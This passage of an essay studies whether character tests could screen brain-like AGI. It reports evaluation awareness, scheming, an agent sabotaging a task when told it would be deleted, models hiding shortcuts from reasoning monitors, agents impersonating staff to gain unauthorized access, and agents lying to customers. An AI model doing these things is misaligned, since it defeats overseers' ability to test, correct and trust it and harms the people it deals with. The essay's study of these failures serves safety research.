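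Cotra considers tests a child might think of. The child could ask for each applicant's plans and choose the most sensible, but a bad plan can sound good to an eight-year-old. The child could choose the applicant whose decisions were most like the child's own. A Sycophant who really ran the company that way would ruin it, and a Schemer could pretend to run it that way for as long as necessary. The child could also let several applicants run the company for a while and keep the one with the best results. A Sycophant would make the results look wonderful, and a Schemer would do honest work until the job was permanent.

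Her two AI examples show why better supervision might catch one model and miss the other. A financial adviser trained on customers' approval might put their money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. An examiner who understood finance and waited long enough would find out. The Schemer is a drug-designing model that has come to care about understanding physics and chemistry, since that helped it early in training. Once it realizes that people are training it and would correct this motive, it gives up chances to do the science it likes and designs drugs exactly as a Saint would, so an examiner would find nothing wrong with the drugs, however closely they looked.

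The comparison holds best when the examiner must judge the quality of the work. The drawer test doesn't require this, because an eight-year-old can count money as well as an accountant. But a superhuman system's most worrying crimes may look like good management to everyone able to check. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes the related point that alignment would be an easy problem if developers only had to train away faults that show plainly in behavior.

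In other ways, the child is worse off than a developer would be. The child can't return an applicant to an earlier state and repeat a test, and can't read anyone's thoughts. Cotra wrote that developers judged models mainly by their behavior because their inner workings were largely inscrutable. That is less true now than it was in 2021. The child also meets the applicants as adults with their plans already made, whereas developers could begin examining an AGI when it was no more capable than a toddler and follow it as it grew. But they would have to hope that a dangerous motive appeared before the skill to hide it, and a good early score might not last, since Cannell expects altruism to fluctuate during childhood.

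Human examiners might also get help from other AIs. Cotra reports that optimists want to reward AI models for reporting one another, so that even a Sycophant would have a reason to expose a Schemer. Shulman's paper suggests a way to avoid relying on copies of one AGI as informers, though he designed it to enforce treaties between countries that distrust each other. Each side would contribute emulations from its own lineage to a joint inspection team, and each inspector could raise the alarm independently. Rival developers could examine each other's AGIs this way, using examiners that might be as clever as the candidates.

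The pessimists in Cotra's account expect most of the models to be Schemers, which wouldn't be motivated by a reward for informing on other models. Once the Schemers together were stronger than humanity, they would gain more by cooperating with one another than by helping people keep them in check. The pessimists also tend to expect only a couple of years between the first true Schemers and models powerful enough to decide humanity's future. If the pessimists are right, developers would have very little time to practice on deceptive candidates they could still outwit.

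## What have character tests of today's AI models shown?

Developers can already practice character tests on today's large language models. They stage temptations, count how often the models misbehave, and in one case brought in a psychiatrist. But language models are only indirect evidence about a brain-like AGI. A language model learns mainly by predicting human text, so it learns to write like both good and bad people. Its developer then trains it to play the character of a helpful assistant. If it behaves kindly in a test, it may be imitating kind people without having anything like a sympathy drive. A brain-like AGI would get its motives from its reward function and its experience, so developers might learn very little about it from a language model's good results.

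Habits that current models pick up during reinforcement learning are better evidence about a brain-like AGI than a pleasant manner that they could have copied from books. Reinforcement learning, which comes after models learn from text, is closer to how such an AGI would learn.

### Questionnaires written for people

The simplest test is to give a model a personality questionnaire written for people. *PsySafe* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this with AI agents that ran mostly on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The agents rated how well 12 statements about the "Dark Triad" described them. The triad is psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to use other people). Agents that agreed more strongly with the statements also behaved more dangerously in their tasks.

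This result seems more encouraging than the record of integrity tests on job applicants, but it doesn't show that a questionnaire would expose an agent with something to gain from a good score. The researchers had instructed agents to adopt dark traits, and the agents had no reason to hide them. The same instructions shaped both their answers and their conduct, so it isn't surprising that the two agreed.

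Answers also change with the role a model is playing. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology at the University of Southern California, studies how readily chatbots take on Dark Triad personalities. Crable reports in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that Lulla needed only a little prompting, and that the chatbots often became darker than she had asked. Prompts for the opposite personality worked much less well and left the models "kind of neutral". Cruelty may be easier to imitate than empathy, or developers may have already trained these chatbots to sound about as kind as they can. In either case, a score describes a model together with its current instructions. Unlike an employer screening an applicant, a chatbot's owner can nearly change its personality by adding a sentence to those instructions.

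Good scores are especially weak evidence of good character, because models can identify which answers look good. When asked, GPT-4 could already fake personality tests better than most students. A chatbot that has learned to be agreeable might give similar answers without being asked and without intending to deceive.

In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) want to replace questionnaires borrowed from human testing with measures designed for AI. They point out that a model can imitate humility or empathy without a stable disposition behind it. For example, it may write "I may be wrong" and still be far too confident. They also expect any fixed set of questions to become less useful as developers train models on similar material, just as coaching makes a human test less useful. Their tests would therefore generate new scenarios, adapt to the model's answers, and track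 its behavior over long interactions.

The result would be a profile instead of a single score. It would cover eight areas, including whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, whether it resists suggestion and whether it stays consistent across contexts. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. When a confident user disputes the correct answers, one model abandons 2 of them and the other abandons 40. An ordinary benchmark would give them the same score, but a profile would show that the second model is much easier to talk into a mistake.

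Such a profile would help a hospital or a law firm choose a dependable assistant, and it might help identify the stubbornly truthful AGI that Byrnes wants. It is less useful against a patient deceiver, which could be well calibrated, hard to sway and consistent while working toward a goal that none of the eight areas measures. The proposal also needs evidence that a profile predicts how the model will act when the stakes are high.

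### A psychiatrist examines Claude

In April 2026 Anthropic went beyond questionnaires by including a clinical psychiatrist's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, the developer's account of its abilities and risks. The psychiatrist held about 20 hours of psychodynamic sessions with the model, according to *Overview*, a summary of the card. Psychodynamic clinicians look for recurring emotional conflicts and for the defenses, such as denial, that people use against unwelcome feelings.

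The psychiatrist found a relatively healthy personality organization and excellent reality testing, the ability to tell the real from the imagined. The model's main concerns were being alone and lacking a continuous identity. It used psychological defenses in 2 percent of its responses, compared with 15 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.

The assessment appears in the part of the card about the model's welfare, and Anthropic did not commission it to test whether the model could be trusted. Another summary, *Section 5*, explains that Anthropic considers it increasingly likely that such models have some form of experience that matters morally. It also gives the practical reason that distress might cause a model to misbehave. There is some evidence for this. When Mythos Preview failed repeatedly at a task, internal activity associated with negative emotions rose, and in some cases the model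 took a shortcut just as activity associated with desperation peaked.

A clinician might therefore notice a source of trouble that a test of conduct would miss. But these findings came from conversation, which is what a language model does best, whereas PCL-R raters also check a prisoner's account against records of what he has done. Anthropic also trains traits such as emotional security into Claude, so a psychiatrist who finds them has partly confirmed that the training worked. The clinical terms come from work with people, and nobody knows whether an AI with few psychological defenses is any safer than one with many.

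The model's record in other tests was mixed. In a separate risk report, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned release so far but said that it sometimes took concerning actions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6. The institute also found it significantly more likely to produce outputs that misrepresented its reasoning, though the later Opus 4.7 did not appear to share these problems. The rate of sabotage may still be low, and these findings don't contradict the psychiatrist, who was assessing something else. But an employer who had read only the clinical report would not have expected them. Cleckley's patients also seemed healthier in conversation than their conduct later showed them to be.

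### How often models notice a test

All these testers face the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The most detailed public account of how it develops is *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published in March 2026 by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya at OpenAI. They studied o3, a reasoning model from 2025, at several points during the reinforcement learning that made it more capable. At first, in 2 percent of alignment tests, o3 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in one. By the end of this training, it did so in 20.6 percent.

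During this stage, o3 had trained on tasks other than alignment tests, and it never mentioned alignment testing in tests of ability. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the increase is part of a broader habit they call metagaming, in which the model looks outside the task's story and reasons about who might be grading or watching it. This can help it earn rewards on many kinds of task, so training may encourage the habit without anyone intending it. They saw the same increase in newer models.

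How often the model reasoned about being evaluated also depended on what was at stake. In one test, OpenAI told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a score above a certain level would block its release. The model reasoned about the evaluation more often as training went on. This increase did not occur when OpenAI reversed the rule so that a low score would block release. Testers may therefore underestimate a model's awareness of being tested if they measure it only where the model has nothing to gain from underperforming.

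Models rarely write about graders in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's turns in sampled conversations, and in about 0.01 percent of its employees' sampled conversations with the coding tool Codex. These figures come from different models and a different mix of tasks, so they don't show how much more suspicious a model is during a test. They do suggest that most everyday requests give models little reason to think about graders.

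Counting what models write also misses suspicions they don't write down, and even the written ones can be hard to recognize. As o3's training went on, it increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, and OpenAI's researchers had to read a great deal of its reasoning before they understood this. An examiner would have the same trouble with the private vocabulary Byrnes describes.

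Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, and whether the models could tell testing from real use. In a discussion of *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*, which describes similar work at Google DeepMind, a reader noted that the British testers had found much higher awareness of being tested, and had confirmed it by showing a model two records, one from a test and one from real use, and asking which was the test.

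A Google DeepMind researcher replied that this method gives an upper limit. A shopkeeper who can compare a forged banknote with a real one, and knows that one of them is forged, will spot the forgery more often than when it arrives alone in a busy hour. Written suspicions probably give something closer to a lower limit. The true rate may lie anywhere between the two, and for a capable model that range can be wide.

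### Whether noticing changes what they do

OpenAI's earlier experiments showed that whether o3 believed it was being tested affected how often it misbehaved, so testers have reason to consider whether a model notices a test.

Test results can be misleading even if a model behaves only slightly better when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of the runs it treats as real and 1 percent of those it treats as tests. If it recognizes 20 percent of tests, testers will see misconduct in (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 5) = 4.2 percent of them. If a later version recognizes 90 percent, testers will see misconduct in (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 5) = 1.4 percent. Misconduct will seem to have fallen by two-thirds, although the new version misbehaves just as often as the old one in runs it treats as real.

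Noticing a test doesn't always improve behavior, though, because much depends on what the model thinks the test is for. The Google DeepMind researchers placed several Gemini models in simulated jobs and found misconduct in about 2 to 3 percent of scenarios, or up to 8 percent when the AI program running the test pushed harder. A Gemini model that recognized a test usually behaved more safely, but sometimes it behaved worse, for instance because it interpreted the test as one of skill at deception that it ought to pass. A job applicant who finds money in an open drawer is unlikely to conclude that the employer is testing their skill at stealing.

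Role-play also makes misconduct harder to interpret. In one scenario, a Gemini model had to summarize a budget that recommended replacing it. The model sabotaged the task in 6.2 percent of runs, but in only 0.2 percent after the researchers removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, which would delete it. The model may have been protecting itself, or it may have been playing a role from a familiar science-fiction plot. The researchers concluded that Gemini models did not appear to be coherently misaligned. One of them added in the discussion that extreme sensitivity to particular phrases is itself a kind of misalignment, because people will never avoid every phrase that triggers misconduct.

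Further training doesn't reliably remove thoughts about the grader. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify a log, its written metagaming fell from 54.9 percent at the end of the ability training to 2.7 percent in the released model, and its misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In the test that gave it a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misconduct from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. OpenAI's researchers couldn't yet tell whether the first result meant that o3 had learned to act well for good reasons or not to write down its thoughts about the test.

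### Tempting Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind has tried to make tests that are harder for models to recognize. Its "honeypots" give a model ordinary programming work in the company's real alignment research code. In one, the model reviews a series of changes that includes an upgrade to the program that monitors models for scheming. An honest assistant has no reason to interfere, but a model trying to escape supervision could find an excuse to cancel the upgrade. The researchers also gave some models a hidden goal to check how well the tests detect scheming, though a model told to scheme may be easier to catch than one that started scheming without being told to.

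Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Gemini 4 Argon, Google's latest major model, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to. But in rare cases during training, it tried to game its grading.

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, describes five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of whether it can reason about itself and its situation. A weaker model that fails them probably couldn't scheme successfully even if it wanted to, so its motives matter less. Developers can't use this argument for models that pass, which would include a superhuman AGI, so they need evidence about those models' motives.

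Argon behaved badly in two outside tests. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment in which the safety research company Trajectory Labs asked some 40 Argon agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and told them never to give up. The agents repeatedly sought unauthorized access to the website of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, and some posed as its employees. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents realized this and went back to the real one. Magalhães's *IA caloteira* (2026) reports that in the other test, Argon refused customers refunds and lied to increase profits.

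These results are compatible with Google's because the honeypots test whether a model wants to weaken its supervision, while the outside tests found one that would do almost anything to finish its assignment. A personnel officer might call the first disloyalty and the second excessive zeal, and a clean record in tests for disloyalty would not have warned Epoch AI. Anthropic (2026) draws a similar distinction in its simulations of models from six developers, between carrying out a user's harmful request and acting on the model's own motives. The Trajectory Labs agents fall somewhere between the two, since people ordered them to keep going but the agents themselves decided to impersonate employees.

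### When punishment removes only the sign

Google's most useful finding for screening came from a small training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways to earn a good grade without really doing the task. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning, and the model wrote about shortcuts less often but didn't take fewer of them.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, which a developer who looked only at the reasoning would have reported as a great improvement. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the signs in its solutions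 accurately reflect how often the model took shortcuts, for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 by the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The run was small and Google did not use it for any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

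Suppose honest work on a hard task succeeds 40 percent of the time and earns 1 point when it does, so it averages 0.4 points. A shortcut that fools the grader 90 percent of the time averages 0.9. If the developer subtracts 0.6 points whenever the model mentions a shortcut, an admitted shortcut averages only 0.3, less than honest work, but an unmentioned one still averages 0.9. The model can recover the lost points by changing a few words of its reasoning, while switching to honest work would reduce its reward from 0.9 to 0.4.

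OpenAI warns that training models directly against metagaming could backfire, because the models may learn to avoid detection. Institutions can also lead people to keep problems secret, as when a missile officer hides depression to keep an assignment.

Google could discover the problem because it could compare the model's reasoning with its solutions. Someone screening for character usually has weaker evidence. They need to know how the candidate will behave once it has power, and its conduct during a test is only a sign of that. If developers punish every theft from the open drawer, they may get an AGI that never steals, but they may instead get one that holds back only when it thinks it might be in a test.

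Correcting a bad result on a character test sometimes improves conduct too. Zhang and colleagues had a second AI rewrite the instructions of agents with high Dark Triad scores until the scores fell below 20, and the agents then behaved less dangerously. The rewriting worked because it changed the instructions that had made the agents dangerous. A developer who finds that an AGI is callous should likewise look for the cause in its drives or upbringing, and keep the test that revealed the callousness out of its training.

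### What should carry over to a brain-like AGI

The danger of punishing visible signs of bad character should also apply to a brain-like AGI, because it depends on learning from rewards, not from text. The danger could be worse if the AGI has a drive for approval. It would then learn from the displeasure of everyone around it as well as from official penalties, so even a tester's disappointed reply could teach it what to hide.

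Evaluation awareness will probably carry over to brain-like AGI too, unless the AGI grows up in something like Cannell's simbox. o3 came to think about graders more often while it was learning from rewards, without any training on alignment tests. Brain-like AGI would learn to predict its rewards, and working out where they come from would help it do so.

A brain-like AGI may not have the changeable personality of a chatbot. A language model has learned to write as thousands of people, while a brain-like AGI would have one set of drives and one life history, so a line of instructions might change its manner without changing its motives. Its answers to a questionnaire could then be about as stable as a person's, and a psychiatrist's concepts might suit an AGI with copied human drives better than they suit Claude. But a stable character is only an advantage if it is good, because an AGI with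 steady selfish motives could keep up a deception more consistently than a chatbot that takes on a new role whenever its prompt changes.

Rates of misconduct shouldn't carry over to a brain-like AGI at all, because it would be a different kind of mind. Gemini's 2 to 3 percent describes only a few models in one collection of scenarios. If Byrnes is right that language models behave decently mostly because they imitate people, the reassuring results carry over least. Researchers who expect AGI to grow out of language models would give those results much more weight.

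Many of these findings also depended on models writing out their reasoning in English. This allowed OpenAI to notice o3's suspicions and Google to compare what its model admitted with what it did. If a brain-like AGI did most of its thinking without words, its examiners would need another way to read its thoughts to make the same comparison.

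## Would a character that passed the test last after deployment?

A brain-like AGI would keep learning for as long as it ran, so the mind a developer tested before release would differ somewhat from the one running a year later. People change too, and some spies began spying only after they had received their clearances. But employers have long experience of how people change and how quickly. A developer would need some reason to expect an AGI to be at least as steady.

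### Two arguments for trusting it

Byrnes describes two arguments for trusting an AGI whose drives are an edited version of human ones. The easy argument is that the AGI falls within the human range in every respect, so everything we know about people also applies to it. For example, we could predict how it would react to a promotion or an insult by looking at how people react to them.

The hard argument needs a theory of how innate drives combine with life experience to produce moral values. Byrnes compares it to a textbook that nobody has written yet. With such a theory, developers could work out the effects of different drives and experiences, and so predict the character of an AGI that was unlike any person.

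Byrnes thinks the easy argument will almost certainly be false. An AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Neuroscientists probably won't work out every circuit behind human social instincts, and he suggests it is more realistic to hope they will understand the 20 percent that produces 80 percent of the behavior. An AGI could also have ten times as many simulated neurons as would fit in a human head. Byrnes doesn't know whether greater intelligence would change its motives. He sees no obvious connection between the two in people. The mathematician Emmy Noether and the physicist William Shockley were both brilliant, but he considers Noether good and Shockley anything but. Even if researchers found a firm pattern in people, he would hesitate to extend it far beyond the human range.

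Human screening relies almost entirely on the easy argument. A score of 65 on an MMPI scale worries clinicians because they know how earlier people with such scores turned out. They don't need to know why the scale works, as long as the next person resembles the earlier ones. Clinicians would have no such history for interpreting an AGI's score. Developers could build one from AGIs of the same design, but only by watching what high and low scorers went on to do, some of which might be disastrous.

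The timing of human checks also depends on the easy argument. Byrnes points out that computer chips switch about ten million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running operations in parallel, a simulated brain could run 1,000 times faster than a human one. It would get 20 years of experience in about a week. It would get five years of experience, once the interval between some security investigations, in less than two days.

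Suppose a person has a one in 10,000 chance of turning dangerous in each year of experience. Over a 40-year career, the risk is about 0.4 percent. An AGI that was just as stable but ran 1,000 times faster would have nearly a 10 percent chance of turning dangerous in its first calendar year. Byrnes stresses that the real speed could be much lower or higher, and an AGI's character might settle with age. Still, a developer who showed that an AGI was as stable as a trustworthy person would not have shown that it was as safe over the same calendar time.

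### How long an upbringing lasts

Programmers who train a game-playing AI choose the environment it learns in. Byrnes thinks this misleads people about brain-like AGI, because its developers would choose only its childhood environment. After that, it would learn from the real world. He compares the developers to parents whose child behaves well at home, then moves to a distant city and over the years finds that other habits and beliefs fit better there.

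As a starting point, he suggests that developers who want an AGI to stay good for a long time should mostly ignore its childhood, because as an adult it will settle into whatever ways of thinking and acting best suit its innate drives and the world it finds. If he is right, a test at the end of childhood partly measures habits that will fade. An AGI that shared its grain in a village where everyone knew everyone might stop sharing in a market full of strangers, if it had shared only because that was the local custom.

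Byrnes calls this model oversimplified and adds several qualifications. People from different cultures and religions have systematically different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect in childhood can do lasting damage. Adults might all drift toward the culture that suited them best if they had unlimited time, but their time is limited. An AGI may also take irreversible actions soon after release, while its upbringing still strongly influences it. And because code is easier to change than a brain, it might edit itself to make its childhood desires permanent. A test at the end of childhood could therefore be a good guide to an AGI's first months but a poor one to its later years. How useful the test is depends on when the AGI makes irreversible decisions.

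He guesses that raising an AGI in a loving family would probably work if it started with the right social instincts. But an AGI that could live through 20 years in a week would spend most of its training waiting for its human parents to respond, and developers who skipped this step would get ahead. He suggests letting it learn mainly by watching videos of people. Developers might even choose whom it admired, which human parents can't do for a teenager. He says in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that an AGI could eventually undo such choices by modifying itself or building a successor. He expects that it wouldn't want to if the plan had worked, though he admits he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

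### Does honesty depend on the chance of getting caught?

Power may change an AGI's conduct even if its motives stay the same. The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue starts from the theory that people mostly seek prestige. That motive does some good among people of roughly equal power, because they can catch and shame one another. But a superintelligence that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains to make them capable of adoring it even more. The pessimist thinks honesty may also last only while getting caught is possible.

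Suppose an agent gains 1 unit from an undetected lie and loses 99 if it is caught. If it cares about nothing else, it will lie whenever its chance of getting caught is below 1 percent. During testing, with examiners checking everything it says, that chance might be 30 percent, so it tells the truth. Two years later it knows much more about how people check things, and it finds a lie with only a 0.5 percent chance of discovery. It tells the lie, though its character hasn't changed since it passed the test. It also had good reason not to lie earlier, because getting caught would have lost it this better opportunity.

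An agent that takes pride in honesty loses some self-respect with every lie, whether or not anyone finds out. If that loss outweighs the 1 unit it would gain by lying, it will tell the truth whether the chance of discovery is 30 percent or zero.

The optimist thinks this kind of pride can survive great power. People sometimes care what a favorite cartoon character would think of them, and since nobody can brainwash a cartoon character, wanting its approval gives them no reason to seize control of anything. The pessimist objects that some people write stories in which their hero praises them, but the optimist dismisses this as very uncommon. The pessimist's better objection is that pride may need occasional real approval and real shame to last, since people often start behaving badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist replies that, if so, some mechanism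 must create this need, and a programmer might be able to adjust it, which the pessimist doubts.

Byrnes's main evidence for motives this sturdy is his own willingness to annoy people when he is confident that he is right. One reader suggested that this willingness may depend on expecting those people to agree with him eventually, which is hard to rule out by introspection. Byrnes also says he is more scrupulous about honesty than most people, so his case may be weak evidence about others.

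The dialogue also describes a slower danger, in which an AGI follows every social norm but still wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible. It might gradually, and even unintentionally, shift the norms until permanent drugged bliss seemed normal. The optimist expects an AGI that cared about its effect on the world to notice the pattern and object. Byrnes concludes that this failure is possible but not inevitable. A test of norm-following would not detect it, because the AGI would always follow the norms of the time.

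### What power did to honest students

Experiments on people offer some evidence about whether honesty survives power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, let Swiss business students divide real money between themselves and others. They described a leader's satisfaction with this formula, slightly relabeled here:

U(x) = M + gx − c(p) × max(x − n, 0)

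M is the leader's starting money, x is how far the leader goes in taking more, and g is the gain from each further step. The norm n is the most that others would accept. Each step beyond it causes the leader discomfort c(p), where p is the leader's power, so the leader breaks the norm when g is greater than c(p). The researchers assumed that this discomfort shrinks as power grows. In these terms, Byrnes's optimist is hoping for an AGI whose discomfort is large and doesn't depend on its power.

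In the first experiment, 162 leaders each made one anonymous decision. Those with one follower and three options had a 39 percent chance of enriching themselves at the group's expense. The chance was 61 percent for leaders with three followers, 59 percent for those with a fourth, greedier option, and 78 percent for those with both.

The second experiment tested whether honest people resist. Several weeks beforehand, the students answered a personality questionnaire that included a measure of honesty. Just before the game, they said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 percent chose the selfish option. Then 168 of them played 15 rounds as leaders. They could choose the standard split, which gave the leader 100 points and the follower 70, or the selfish one, which gave the leader 150 and the follower 10. After five rounds, 72 of the leaders got two more followers. After ten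 rounds, these leaders could also take 250 points and leave each follower 10.

Among leaders who had said beforehand that the selfish option was wrong, 47 percent of those without extra power never chose a selfish option in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 percent of those with extra power. Honest leaders had made fewer selfish choices at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. If that is right, a character test given before a promotion can show who will behave well at first, but not who will continue to.

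The experiment had only 72 powerful leaders, so it could easily have missed a moderate protective effect. Power also came with a bigger temptation. The chance that a powerful leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 percent when the extra followers arrived, and then to 39 percent when the greedier option tripled the possible gain. Some leaders may have been responding to the money more than to the power. This distinction may hardly matter for an AGI, since great power would also bring large rewards.

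The experiment also gives the optimist some support. The leaders were anonymous, so their followers couldn't shame them, yet 13 of the 67 powerful leaders who had rejected the selfish option never took it. Fear of getting caught probably wasn't their main reason for holding back. But they earned about $59 on average, and we don't know what they would have done for far more money.

### Corrupted, or corrupt already?

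Other research disagrees about how much of the problem comes from power itself. Across 132 samples, people with more power behaved less ethically on average, while people with more status (the respect of others) behaved more ethically. But powerful people might behave badly because power changed them or because people who behave badly seek power. An examiner could hope to identify people who already behave badly before they gain power.

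Five studies with 1,366 people point toward the second explanation. In one, 179 working adults rolled a virtual die five times and reported the total. They needed at least 14 to qualify for well-paid extra work, but the researchers had fixed the total at 12. About 35 percent falsely reported 14 or more. People in senior jobs cheated more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for dominance, a forceful and assertive personality that was more common among them. In other studies, giving people power at random had inconsistent effects.

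Some earlier experiments also found that character affects how people use power. Bendahan and colleagues cite research in which power led people to behave more selfishly if being moral mattered less to them. In their own experiment, power had the largest effect on leaders with high testosterone. Mead (2018) later suggested that power makes such people feel more entitled. An AGI would have no testosterone, but it might have drives that respond to power in a similar way, and a questionnaire about honesty might miss them.

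Having an audience also seems to matter. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results on whether feeling powerful makes people more helpful or generous. People who felt powerful were more helpful by 0.75 standard deviations when others could see what they did. In private they were less helpful by 0.37, though the margin of error just includes zero. The exact figures are doubtful, because only 23 of the results came from studies that made clear whether anyone could see, and some margins of error in the published table don't match the effects beside them. If the pattern is real, an openly supervised trial of power would make candidates look better than they are. That is a reason to give a candidate power when it thinks nobody is watching, as Cannell's final trial tries to do.

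In research with British and Chinese participants, whether power led to corruption depended on people's cultural values, which suggests that upbringing can have a lasting influence. According to a research summary from SPSP, power may either increase or reduce cheating, depending on which thoughts it makes people trust. All of these experiments studied people, and none gave them power close to that of a superhuman AGI. For a developer, the results are mainly a reason not to assume that someone who is honest without power will stay honest after gaining it.

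### Would a cautious AGI rather be paid?

Byrnes warns that a ruthless AGI afraid of getting caught would wait for a really good plan. A commenter on the *Notes* replied that a sufficiently cautious AGI might prefer to keep cooperating, whatever its goals. The commenter relied on Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), in which William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose training AIs to care less about each extra dollar than about the one before, and then paying them for their work.

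Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion would have a 50 percent chance of winning it the universe. If it values resources in simple proportion, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. MacAskill and Thornley's cautious AI values wealth of w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The AI's utility from x dollars, 1 − e^(−0.01x), rises quickly and then levels off just below 1, so owning the universe is worth hardly more to the AI than owning $1,000. A 50 percent chance of owning the universe is therefore worth about 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, it will cooperate when 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.5. A payment of $394 is enough, or about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10 percent a year.

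More generally, let s be the chance that a rebellion succeeds and q the chance that people pay. Cooperating is the better choice if x is greater than −100 × ln(1 − s/q). With a 99 percent chance of payment, about $70 is enough when rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success, and about $460 when it has a 98 percent chance. If rebellion has a 99.5 percent chance of success, no payment is enough. Forethought accepts that the method fails for AIs that are nearly certain to win. MacAskill and Thornley hope to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could then help to align the stronger ones.

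Byrnes doubts that a cautious AGI would give people good advice on the problem he worries about most, how to stop someone else's rogue superintelligence. In his example, the AGI could rebel with an even chance of success, give pleasing but useless advice and enjoy $500 before the rogue system destroyed everyone, or give honest advice, which people might reject. Rebellion would be a better choice for the AGI than honest advice unless the advice had more than a 50 percent chance of working, and Byrnes is pessimistic about that.

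The commenter conceded that Byrnes had found a real flaw, but expected the chance to be much higher if people let the AGI carry out its own plans. Byrnes replied that an AGI with that much freedom would already have escaped human control, without taking any risk. The commenter countered that the AGI would still cooperate as long as it thought payment at least as likely as a successful rebellion. If it controlled the money itself, the commenter argued, it could be almost sure of payment.

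The proposal weakens the claim that a ruthless AGI must eventually strike. It doesn't make a passed test more informative about motives, since a cautious schemer and a kind AGI would both have clean records. But the schemer's record would probably stay clean after release for as long as a rebellion might fail, because its caution would deter it. One reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that the first rebellion would then come only when nobody could stop it, with no smaller failures beforehand as a warning. The reply was that people could pay AIs to reveal their misalignment, which would provide the warning without the damage. Developers would also have to train the caution in low-stakes situations, and nobody knows whether it would carry over to a chance of ruling the world, or last through years of further learning.

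### Locked values and drifting ones

A developer might try to prevent drift by making some of the AGI's values permanent. Byrnes calls the difficulty with this the "value drift dilemma" in the *Notes*. If developers leave the AGI free to change values such as "torture is bad", they can't work out what it will want after great changes in technology and understanding. If they make those values permanent, they rule out moral progress and make the AGI brittle, because a value that made sense in the old world may not fit the new one.

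Suppose developers permanently forbid an AGI from letting anyone die. Later, a patient asks it to copy her mind to a computer and let her body die. The rule doesn't settle whether this would save her or kill her, and an AGI that could never reconsider its idea of death might give a bad answer to everyone who asked.

Trainers might shape the AGI's gut reactions by labeling examples as honest or dishonest, which creates a related dilemma. If they keep adding labels, new technology will eventually create cases where the labels no longer match what the trainers meant by honesty, and the AGI will learn to follow the labels. If they stop, the AGI's understanding will keep developing while its reactions stay tied to its old ideas.

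An afternoon of thinking about philosophy might be enough on its own to cause this in an AGI. Byrnes cites Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, who argued that learning to see the world as nothing but particles is more disturbing than losing faith in God. Losing faith is a fairly mild change because the rest of the believer's world, including other people, stays in place. If the world is only particles, it is no longer obvious which arrangements of them a wish for people's happiness refers to.

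Byrnes says both sides of each dilemma seem unacceptable to him, and that he used to alternate between plans, rejecting one as too rigid and the next as too loose. He now tentatively prefers to leave values open and keep updating the reactions, which is how human societies already work. He hopes that an AGI would use its foresight to protect what it cared about most. One commenter similarly suggested that an AGI would refuse to modify itself in a certain way if it foresaw that the change would lead to torture.

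If the AGI's values stay open to change after deployment, a character test measures only its starting values, though it could also check whether the AGI wants to keep them. In a simbox, for example, a spell might let agents rewrite their own desires, and observers could see whether a kind agent used it to stop caring about its neighbors. If the values are locked, a test result should remain true for longer, but it won't show what those values will lead the AGI to do in a world the testers never imagined.

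### Testing again

Security agencies responded to changes in their employees by checking them continuously, and an AGI developer could do the same. The developer would also have a saved copy of the AGI from the day of release, so examiners could put the old and current versions through the same new scenes and compare them. If the current version had become more willing to deceive customers, they could look for the experiences that changed it, or go back to the saved copy and lose whatever the AGI had learned since.

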